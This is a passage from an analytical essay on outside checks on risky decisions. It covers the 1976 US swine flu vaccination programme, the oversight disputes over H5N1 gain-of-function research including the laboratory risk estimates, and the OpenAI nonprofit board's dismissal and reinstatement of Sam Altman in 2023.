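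Schmeck recalled that the question was serious and that nobody answered it. Alexander was a mild man with a reputation for caution, and other members remembered only that he had said something about stockpiling. Sencer, who was chairing the meeting, did not pursue it. He and his staff had rejected stockpiling the day before, because a vaccinated person needs about two weeks to become immune and air travellers could spread flu across the country faster than that. This was a reasonable argument against waiting for an outbreak before vaccinating, but it left open what the government should do if no outbreak came.

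The minutes recorded agreement to produce the vaccine and to plan for giving it. In April, Alexander wrote to Sencer that he had not agreed to giving the vaccine without another outbreak, and suggested waiting until September to see whether one occurred. In June, Sabin changed sides and proposed storing the vaccine and training volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area in a day or two. Sencer argued against this and prevailed, with support from state officials who said their plans had gone too far to change.

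Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later turned Alexander's question into a general tool for decision-makers. Before deciding, an official asks the experts what new information would change their advice. The experts must then explain how their conclusion depends on the evidence, in front of colleagues who can challenge them, and the official can notice if they have no answer without understanding virology.

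In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their report, Neustadt and Fineberg say they would ideally have made the experts state probabilities. When two people give different numbers, they have to explain why. But many doctors thought it unprofessional to put numbers on a judgement, and Sencer was proud of having refused. Alexander's question was the next best thing. A good answer would have said which evidence mattered, by when, and what the government would do instead. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest an automatic trigger for mass vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a given size. With invented thresholds, a fuller answer might have looked like this:

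| What officials find | What the government does |
|---|---|
| No spread between people outside Fort Dix | Makes and stores the vaccine, trains vaccinators, and reviews the plan on 1 September, after the southern winter |
| One outbreak elsewhere, with at least 20 confirmed cases in people who had no contact with pigs | Vaccinates the surrounding region and sends stocks to every state |
| Outbreaks in two regions within a month, or one that kills more than 1 in 200 of those infected | Vaccinates the whole country |
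| A serious side effect in more than 1 in 200,000 people, with no swine flu spreading | Suspends vaccination |

Officials would have set these numbers in March, before they had a programme to defend, and that timing matters more than the exact values. Frontier developers have since announced thresholds of this kind for their models.

The CDC had an argument against stockpiling the vaccine until a trigger. In May its staff estimated that restarting from a stockpile would take two to four weeks of hiring and training, followed by about seven weeks to vaccinate 160 million people with 4,000 jet injectors. Immunity would take another two weeks to develop, so the last people would be protected 11 to 13 weeks after the trigger. CDC officials expected a pandemic strain to become widespread in less than two months, which meant that many people would have caught it before they were protected.

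The staff acknowledged that they might have overestimated how fast the flu would spread by using the 1957 and 1968 pandemics as models. They had also assumed a six-day working week and a largely untrained workforce. One state health commissioner told Neustadt and Fineberg that six weeks would have been enough in a real emergency. But the programme never gave more than about 6.4 million shots in a week, and at that rate 160 million would have taken 25 weeks. An outbreak would have brought far more volunteers and patients, but nobody knew how many. Storing the vaccine for a year would have cost only $7–8 million, so the main objection to waiting was that more people might die if a pandemic moved fast.

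### What the insurers' refusal showed

The programme's first serious obstacle came from insurance companies. Courts had begun to make vaccine manufacturers pay for injuries even when they had made the vaccine properly. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld a $200,000 award to a baby who had caught polio after receiving Sabin's vaccine, because the manufacturer had not adequately warned of the risk. In April 1976 Merck's insurer told the company that covering swine flu vaccine was not feasible at "virtually any price". Government lawyers hoped to solve the problem through contract wording, but on 25 June the insurers' trade association told officials that none of the four manufacturers would have cover after 30 June. The manufacturers kept making the vaccine but would not bottle it.

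Insurers can be a useful outside check because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. In 1976, however, they were worried about the number of claims. If tens of millions of people were vaccinated, many would fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence, and the insurers would have to pay lawyers to fight even baseless suits. They had no comparable programme to base a cost estimate on. One company president told Neustadt and Fineberg that if the public really was in danger, the government should take the risk.

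An insurer that was certain the vaccine was safe and a pandemic was coming could still have refused coverage, because it would have paid for the lawsuits and received nothing for the lives saved. So the insurers' refusal was weak evidence about the vaccine's safety and almost no evidence about the likelihood of a pandemic. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, complained that insurers were covering riskier vaccination programmes for a fraction of what they wanted for this one. The insurers eventually proposed terms, but could not find enough backers for the larger losses.

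Their refusal exposed poor planning. Even before Fort Dix, the CDC had proposed a law to deal with vaccine injuries, and Sencer and Millar say the proposal came back with a handwritten note, "This is not a problem." They also believe the dispute persuaded the public that something was wrong with the vaccine. Many people may have mistaken a judgement about legal costs for one about safety.

The delay gave the government a chance to reconsider. On 19 July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. This was accurate, but most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely with each week without a case. Nobody had given Ford a probability estimate in March, so Cooper had none to revise. Ford decided to continue the programme.

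Congress was reluctant to pass the liability bill until early August, when a mysterious respiratory disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For four days, swine flu seemed a possible cause. The CDC ruled it out on 5 August, but the scare had increased support for the bill. On 10 August Congress passed a law under which people claiming injury would sue the federal government. The House voted three to one in favour, though its members did not have copies of the bill. The insurers then agreed to cover negligence by the manufacturers, for $8.5 million in premiums. Their earlier refusal had delayed vaccination from July to October. Congress resolved the dispute by moving the risk to taxpayers, without settling whether healthy people needed the vaccine yet.

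### What happened

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died shortly after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Nine states suspended vaccination, and news agencies began counting deaths across the country. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. Millar pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a shot. The CDC had expected such deaths but had not warned the public, partly because it feared discouraging people from getting vaccinated.

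By mid-December the programme had vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice as many as any earlier flu campaign. Some small states vaccinated 80 percent of their adults, while others vaccinated no more than 10 percent. Most children were not vaccinated. Trials had shown in June that a single dose worked poorly in them, and by November there was enough suitable vaccine for only about one child in twelve. One official later said that he and his colleagues had known since June that children would not be vaccinated unless the flu spread explosively, but felt unable to say so.

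The pandemic never came. Doctors found one unexplained case of swine flu in Missouri and a few elsewhere in people who had been near pigs.

In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, after a flu shot. A state official, Denton Peterson, called the CDC, but the doctor he spoke to showed no interest in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature and found earlier reports of the syndrome after flu shots. More cases soon appeared in Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. By 14 December the CDC knew of 54 cases in ten states, 30 of them in people who had recently had the shot.

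The programme had a better system for detecting side effects than any earlier programme, and the system's designer had expected some neurological complications. But nobody had decided what to do if any occurred. Officials stopped vaccinating on 16 December, largely because they could not yet state the risk on a consent form. In January the advisory committee estimated one extra case for every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinations, which implies 200 to 400 extra cases in 40 million people. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at about one in two million, which implies roughly 20 deaths. These were early estimates. Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar maintained that the cause was still unclear, though they accepted that most experts had seen an excess of cases.

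### A bad outcome or a bad decision

Neustadt and Fineberg think that "all-out action was a mistake" without clearer signs of danger, though they would still have started making vaccine at the first hint of a killer flu. They mainly criticise Sencer for tying the decision to make vaccine to the decision to use it. The manufacturers needed an order within about two weeks, but nobody needed to decide in March whether to vaccinate healthy people in the autumn. Once Ford had announced both together, dropping the vaccinations would have looked like a retreat.

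They also found that experts had been overconfident in theories based on two or three pandemics, and that too few independent scientists had examined the reasoning. The people involved had motives other than money. Reuel Stallones, a member of the advisory committee, saw a chance to "strike a blow for epidemiology", and Cooper hoped to build public support for preventive medicine. Colleagues warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. However, some of his staff supported the programme even though they thought it would bring the CDC nothing but trouble.

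Sencer and Millar reply that "it is better to err on the side of overreaction" when lives are at stake. They argue that if officials had waited for the virus to spread, it would have spread faster than any campaign could vaccinate people. They estimate the programme's direct cost at under $500 million in 2006 dollars, far less than the cost of a pandemic. They defend the government for putting the public's protection first, but concede that the decision to begin vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves serious debate.

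Both accounts come from people with a stake in how the programme was judged. Sencer lost his job over it, and Millar had run it. Joseph Califano, the health secretary who removed Sencer, commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg's report, and they wrote it knowing that no pandemic had come. Still, both pairs support making the vaccine and disagree mainly about whether to use it before a second outbreak.

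The direct cost also leaves out wider effects on public health. A CDC official said in December 1976 that measles cases were up 64 percent on the year before, and blamed the swine flu programme for drawing staff away. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination. *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues, 2009), written during a later swine flu outbreak, describes early action as accepting a small but nearly certain harm to avoid an uncertain one. As with buying fire insurance, the absence of a disaster is poor evidence that the decision was bad.

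A rough calculation shows how much depended on the odds. Suppose that a pandemic would kill 33,000 Americans, the number Sencer's memorandum gave for 1968–69. Suppose also that vaccinating everyone early, and not waiting for a second outbreak, would save half of them. That fraction is invented. Vaccinating 200 million people would cause about 100 deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome at the early estimate. On deaths alone, vaccinating early is better only if the chance of a pandemic is above

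100 ÷ 16,500 ≈ 0.6 percent.

In March, most committee members privately gave odds more than three times that threshold. Even if they had known about the side effect, this calculation would still have favoured vaccinating early. A pandemic as deadly as that of 1918 would make the case much stronger. But at the committee's January estimate, 200 million vaccinations would also have caused 1,000 to 2,000 extra cases of paralysis, and counting those raises the threshold.

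The decision to vaccinate was easier to defend in March than in October. By then nearly eight months had passed without another outbreak, including a winter in the southern hemisphere, and the chance of a pandemic may have become too low to justify vaccination. Alexander had suggested reviewing the evidence in September, but the government spent that month preparing to vaccinate.

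## Making dangerous flu viruses to prevent a pandemic

Fear of an influenza pandemic has also led virologists to make dangerous viruses on purpose. In 2011 two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. If the altered viruses could spread between people, a laboratory accident might start the pandemic the researchers wanted to prevent.

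The researchers argued that the same changes might occur in nature. Some flu experts had doubted that H5N1 was a serious pandemic threat, and the experiments showed that it could become transmissible between mammals. Health agencies could then look for the same changes in viruses from birds and patients, and start making vaccine early. But even if the danger was real, the work could increase it, which is also a problem with the argument for building AI.

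Both groups worked under subcontracts of a single award from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. NIAID is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The heads of both agencies understood the science well but had also funded the work, which they defended in a Washington Post article that virology.ws quotes in *N.Y. Times: H5N1 ferret research should not have been done*.

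### How the biosecurity board changed its mind

The first outside check came after the experiments were over, when US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in late 2011 to look at the two papers the groups had submitted to Science and Nature. The board advises the government on research that others could misuse. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes it as affiliated with NIH, with 25 voting members from fields including microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing.

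The main history of what followed is *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), by Gerald Epstein, a former White House biosecurity official. Epstein writes that the board recommended that the journals publish the papers without certain details that could help someone misuse the work, though it had no legal power to make them comply. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

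Between the two decisions, Fouchier changed how he described his virus. He had first called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but by early 2012 he was stressing that it spread less readily than seasonal flu and that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, said the original paper had led members to believe that airborne infection was lethal too.

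Two critics of the experiments, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby, later collected these statements. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), they also point out that only six ferrets had caught the engineered virus through the air. All six survived, but that result is compatible with a true death rate as high as 46 percent. Fouchier's later description may have been more accurate, but the board relied on him for both descriptions.

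### Pauses by the researchers and the government

Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days. They decided for themselves what the pause covered and when to end it, extending it past the 60 days and ending it a year after it began.

The US health department then set seven conditions for funding such work on H5N1. The first was that the virus must be one that could arise in nature. Epstein considers this condition the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus is very unlikely to arise outside the laboratory, studying it offers little protection, and the laboratory becomes the most likely source of an outbreak. Another condition was that no safer method could answer the same question.

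In 2014 a series of accidents at government laboratories revived the dispute. Staff shipped live anthrax in place of killed samples, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None involved an engineered pandemic virus, but the laboratories should have been among the safest in the country. That October the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

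*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) reports that the pause affected 18 of more than 250 NIH projects on influenza and coronaviruses. The pause let the government stop research it funded, but did not bind laboratories with private or foreign funding.

### Two estimates of the same risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause and wanted the government to use it to calculate the risk. They offered a rough version, which multiplies three quantities:

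expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × deaths if it does.

For the first, they used US records from 2004 to 2010 of laboratories handling dangerous microbes. Workers in high-containment laboratories caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Simple models and a simulation put the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak at 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying these gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

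They estimated deaths by assuming that 24 to 38 percent of 7 billion people would catch the virus and that 1 to 60 percent of those infected would die. They concluded that one laboratory doing this work would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per year. Their figure of 2 million deaths for the mildest pandemic looks like a slip, because their own factors multiply to about 17 million, and only the larger number fits their final low estimate of 2,000.

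Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that this ignored the precautions in his laboratory. Using the same records, he concluded that an infection there would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. The high end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is about once in 800 years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million, which breaks down as follows.

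| Fouchier's step | His basis | Divides the risk by about |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, per worker, for a staff of ten | None recorded in 70,000 worker-years, so he uses fewer than one | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | Assumption | 10 |
| Vaccine prevents infection | 65 percent effective | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 80 percent effective | 5 |
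| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | Assumption, citing flu studies | 100 |
| Quarantine after any exposure | One contact or none, where an adult would normally have about 100 | 100 |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | Ferret experiments | 2 |

Three of these steps, the factor of 10 for precautions and the two factors of 100, together account for a factor of 100,000. Without them the two estimates would differ by a factor of about 400.

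The evidence for these three steps is thin. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew how much the extra precautions helped and that he was assuming a factor of at least 10. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated from clinical data that the amount of virus given off falls by a factor of 5 to 8, even with prompt treatment. The quarantine figure is reasonable only if somebody notices the exposure.

Multiplying these factors also assumes that they fail independently, but one unnoticed infection would defeat several at once. Suppose one infection in ten (an invented figure) goes unnoticed until the worker has gone home. Those workers would be neither quarantined nor treated, and vaccination alone may do little to make them less infectious. If Fouchier's other numbers are right, the chance that an infection spreads is then about 0.1 × 2.5 to 30 percent, or 0.25 to 3 percent, which is a thousand times his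 figure. The high end of his range becomes one escape in 33 million years. If that escape killed 1.6 billion people, the worst case that Lipsitch and Inglesby's factors allow, there would still be about 50 expected deaths a year.

His starting point is also too favourable. He left out bacterial infections but included workers from bacterial laboratories in the total. When an event has not happened in 70,000 worker-years, the usual statistical upper limit is 3 in 70,000, not 1 in 70,000. Some workers in the original records were already vaccinated, so dividing again for vaccination partly double-counts that protection.

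Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has weaknesses. They applied an average accident rate, calculated from four infections, to a laboratory with unusually strong precautions. Their worst case assumes that an altered virus would spread like pandemic flu and still have the death rate of recorded H5N1 cases, which may be too high because doctors may miss mild cases. They acknowledged several of these problems. Fouchier's laboratory was probably much safer than their figure implies, but there is no good evidence that it was millions of times safer.

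In his April 2015 *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier conceded that the factor of 10 needs further analysis, that vaccines are not readily available for some of the viruses under study, and that safety equipment cannot stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the lab. He still considered the risk negligible.

Fouchier wrote that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably not spread as well in people. This argument also weakens the case for doing the research, because the experiments help health agencies only if changes that matter in ferrets also matter in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby illustrate this with a simplified case in which only a quarter of the ferret viruses are dangerous to humans. The risk falls by three-quarters, but three out of four warnings based on the research are then false alarms. Fouchier answered that animal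 results can teach scientists how transmission works, even if the results need careful checking before anyone applies them to humans.

### What someone without a stake could check

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no clear personal stake to direct the risk assessment, but neither side met that standard. Fouchier disclosed funding from NIAID and the European Union, and a patent related to flu research. His critics did not stand to lose experiments like his, but they had publicly argued against the work. The experiments with advisers paid a flat fee suggest that taking a side is enough to bias a person's judgement.

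Much of the dispute could be checked without expertise in virology. A statistician could have found the error in one calculation and the mismatched totals in the other. With access to the right records, an outsider could have settled more. The CDC had not published its infection counts alongside the number of laboratories at each safety level, so outsiders could not calculate a proper rate. A laboratory's incident log would show how long workers took to report exposures, which affects the quarantine factor. Fouchier had published his workers' antibody levels, which were far above those usually considered protective against seasonal flu.

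AIHA (2024), an American association of workplace health specialists, reports more than 2,300 laboratory-acquired infections between 1979 and 2015. That number cannot give an infection rate without the hours worked, and many infections go unreported. Nobody could ethically test whether the altered viruses spread between people. Fouchier also said he could not disclose his laboratory's security measures in detail, though institutional and government inspectors had approved them.

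NIH commissioned a full risk-benefit study from Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, which delivered it in April 2016. Gryphon mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because data on human error in laboratories were too poor to estimate reliably how often accidents would happen. The study helped identify the riskiest experiments but could not settle the dispute over absolute risk.

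### Four projects in seven years

In December 2017, the health department replaced the pause with a review framework. A panel above NIH would examine proposals likely to create a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen, and any it rejected could not get funding. This was meant to keep NIH from being the final judge of work it wanted to fund.

But the panel saw only four projects in seven years. It approved two with changes in 2018. The department began funding a third in 2019, but only its less dangerous parts, and the panel rejected the fourth in 2024. Epstein writes that the low number surprised people who had helped design the policy. He contrasts it with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some respondents probably misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the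 same institution. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that risky projects were not reaching the panel.

NIH decided which of its grants met the definition. The best-known case is its funding of coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied, which Epstein thinks was within its discretion. But it required the researchers in advance to stop and report any altered virus that grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. This requirement was a clear answer to Alexander's question, but it depended on the researchers to report against their own interests. In 2021 NIH said that the grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH has said that the project's viruses were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have produced it.

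The public could not tell whether the panel's few decisions were sound, because the department did not publish its reviews. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) recommended that the government publish the reviews and require approval by senior officials.

Much of the difficulty is finding independent reviewers. The people best able to judge a virology experiment are other virologists, many of whom depend on the same agency for grants and would face the same rules. Even an honest reviewer may assume that the field's work is worth its risks. The same concern applies to AI evaluators who depend on the companies they assess. The biosecurity board reduced the problem by including people from other fields, but their judgement of the danger still depended on what specialists told them.

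### The 2024 policy and its replacement

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, to take effect a year later. It covered viruses causing moderate as well as severe disease and ended earlier exemptions for vaccine work and surveillance. It also dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle. Epstein finds this hard to explain and worries that observers will suspect an agency of wanting to do experiments that the principle would have blocked.

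On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous work of this kind and called for new rules. The United States Government (2026) issued those rules on 20 July 2026 as its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The new policy bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the results could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Research that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead after review.

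Several provisions address the failures of the 2017 framework. Researchers must state in writing whether their project falls under the rules, and their institutions must certify the answer. A single independent body will review doubtful cases for the whole government and may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers said the rules did not apply. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a report each year.

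The policy does not define a conflict of interest. If an NIH grant counts as one, few active virologists can serve, and if it doesn't, the old problem remains. The federal funding agencies set up the body, and its verdict is formally a recommendation to them. The ban still applies only to federally funded work, though institutions that receive any federal money must report similar work they do with other funding.

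Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the review body. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days to issue detailed guidance and another gives them 180, so the guidance was due on either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* expected the rules to take effect in mid-November. The 2025 funding suspension stays in force until both the body and the guidance exist, even if agencies miss a deadline.

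### What strict review costs

Researchers have long argued that pauses stop useful work. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a 2016 journal commentary, warned that the longer the 2014 pause lasted, the more likely important studies were to move elsewhere or not happen at all. Moving the studies would not necessarily make them safer. Fouchier also argued that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, so the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory.

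His comparison leaves out how much the experiments reduce the natural risk. CDC scientists said they had sent teams to Cambodia partly because viruses there carried changes that the ferret experiments had identified. This shows that officials used the results, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions, since nobody knew whether those viruses were more dangerous than others. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argue that such risks are acceptable only if safer methods cannot provide the same benefit. The money spent on these experiments could also pay for other flu research, which might bring unexpected benefits too.

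The researchers have a stronger case against the 2026 rules than they had against the 2014 pause. In a statement quoted by CIDRAP, the American Society for Microbiology said that the policy defines several categories of research broadly and that shutting them down would impede the response to future outbreaks. The 2025 order had already paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so these projects are very different from making pandemic flu. In the same report, the immunologist Gigi Gronvall said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter oversight for more than a decade, said the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. His doubts are harder to explain by self-interest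 than those of scientists whose grants are at stake.

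## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its power to stop the company

OpenAI's founders tried to put a check inside the organisation. They set it up as a charity in 2015, and when it created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise capital, the charity's board kept control of both. The directors answered to no shareholders and could dismiss the chief executive. They dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within five days he was back and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving.

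### A charity in charge of a company

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

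Investors in the for-profit arm accepted a cap on their returns of up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that without a cap, the company might chase unlimited value and release something catastrophically dangerous. The cap was a weaker restraint than it sounds, because someone who invested $10 million under the highest cap could still make $1 billion, and below that level the cap did nothing to reduce the appeal of extra profit.

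In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

This partly answers Alexander's question, because OpenAI said in advance what evidence should change its course. But the Charter does not name anyone to decide whether the condition holds, and it gives outsiders no way to force a decision. The timing condition may now be close to being met. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, notes that OpenAI has predicted AI might be able to do all AI research within 18 months. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several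 years. A rival at a similar level might then meet the two-year test too. OpenAI could still argue that no rival is ahead of it, or that none is careful enough, but it would be judging its own competitors.

The Charter's promise to stop competing and help another project was written for a situation with a single leading project. There are several well-funded developers at the frontier, and if OpenAI stopped to help one of them, the others would keep competing. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new statement of principles omits the promise. The old Charter was still on the company's website in June, and an agreement with California requires OpenAI to publish it.

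### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chairman, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did not work for the company. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. In a public statement, they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its oversight, but they gave no examples.

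Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, report that Brockman resigned the same day. He said that only one manager, chief technology officer Mira Murati, had known of the plan in advance. The board made Murati interim chief executive. By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing the board to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

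On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new laboratory. Nearly 670 of about 700 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to join the two men at Microsoft unless the board reinstated them and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.

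The directors also talked to Anthropic that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, described the talks in a 2025 deposition and said they ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. The plan is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to giving way to a developer with a stronger reputation for safety, though Sutskever did not present it as an application of the Charter.

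Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board made up of D'Angelo, former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat, but Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### What the directors said they had seen

Toner gave a fuller account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had told the board in October 2023 that they did not trust Altman, and had supplied screenshots and documents.

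Sutskever had also written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. In his deposition, he said most of its screenshots had come from Murati and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. The directors had evidence from several senior people, but some of it was second-hand, and they had not heard Altman's answer to it.

After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also criticised the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance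 for Altman to respond.

Altman's firing does not appear to have been a dispute about safety in the narrow sense, though many people still describe it that way. When Emmett Shear became interim CEO, he said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety, and he had no obvious reason to protect Altman. No director has said that a particular model was too dangerous to release.

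But the directors' complaint was still relevant to safety. If a chief executive misleads outside directors about which tests a model has passed and what went wrong, the directors can't judge whether a release is safe, even if every earlier release was. One former director said the board fired Altman to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. WilmerHale's finding and the directors' account can both be true. Each side also had a reputation to protect, since the new board had reinstated Altman and the old directors had nearly broken up the company.

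The dispute came up again in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor. He accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit's mission by commercialising its technology with Microsoft. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them. On 18 May 2026 the jury ruled against Musk. The verdict does not settle whether the directors had good reason to fire Altman, because the jurors could have believed all of their testimony and still rejected Musk's claims.

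### Why legal control was not enough

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and even WilmerHale agreed that they had used it lawfully. *Amoral Drift* offers an explanation of why they still lost. Its title comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued that listed companies tend to lose their social commitments. Each small shareholder has too little influence to feel responsible for what the company does, so even those with a conscience will sell to a bidder who promises higher profits by less ethical methods. Directors who fear such a bid adopt those methods themselves before one is made.

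OpenAI had protected itself against shareholders, but it could not operate without its employees and Microsoft, and it had paid both partly with a share of future profits. *Amoral Drift* calls such people and firms "superstakeholders". OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so the employees' shares nearly tripled in value. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of a deal to buy some of those shares and considered writing their value down to zero. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and Altman had once said OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers.

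The chapter acknowledges that this account is partly speculation. Employees might have signed the letter even if they had owned no shares, because the board had fired a popular leader and would not say why. In the letter, they complained that the directors were incompetent. They would have written much the same letter whether they were motivated by money or by loyalty. Outsiders could learn little from it about Altman's honesty, because most of the people who signed it had not seen the evidence against him.

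The directors could have given them examples. Toner said they kept the plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop it. That reasonably explains why they didn't consult widely before the vote. It is a weaker reason for giving no examples in the four days afterwards, though the executives who had come forward may have feared retaliation.

Sutskever testified that when executives warned the board it was about to destroy the company, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. She had a point, because the mission was to benefit humanity and the Charter allowed for someone else to build AGI. But although the board could close OpenAI, it couldn't stop the research, because the employees would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no charity had control.

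Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They did not trust Altman to run OpenAI safely, but he still runs it, while they and several leading safety researchers have left. Fried is right about the result, but the directors could not have foreseen it, and nobody can say how OpenAI would have developed if they had not acted.

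*Amoral Drift* considers tying employees' shares to safety, so that they would receive fewer after an accident. But the board would be measuring safety, and the board itself might have drifted. Such awards also usually pay out after about three years, and the worst dangers might appear much later.

### What two attorneys general obtained

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Most people could only object, but the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could intervene because they supervise charities on the public's behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries Delaware's attorney general represents in this case as "all of humanity." Her office began its review in October 2024 and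 hired its own financial adviser. OpenAI dropped the original plan after both states intervened.

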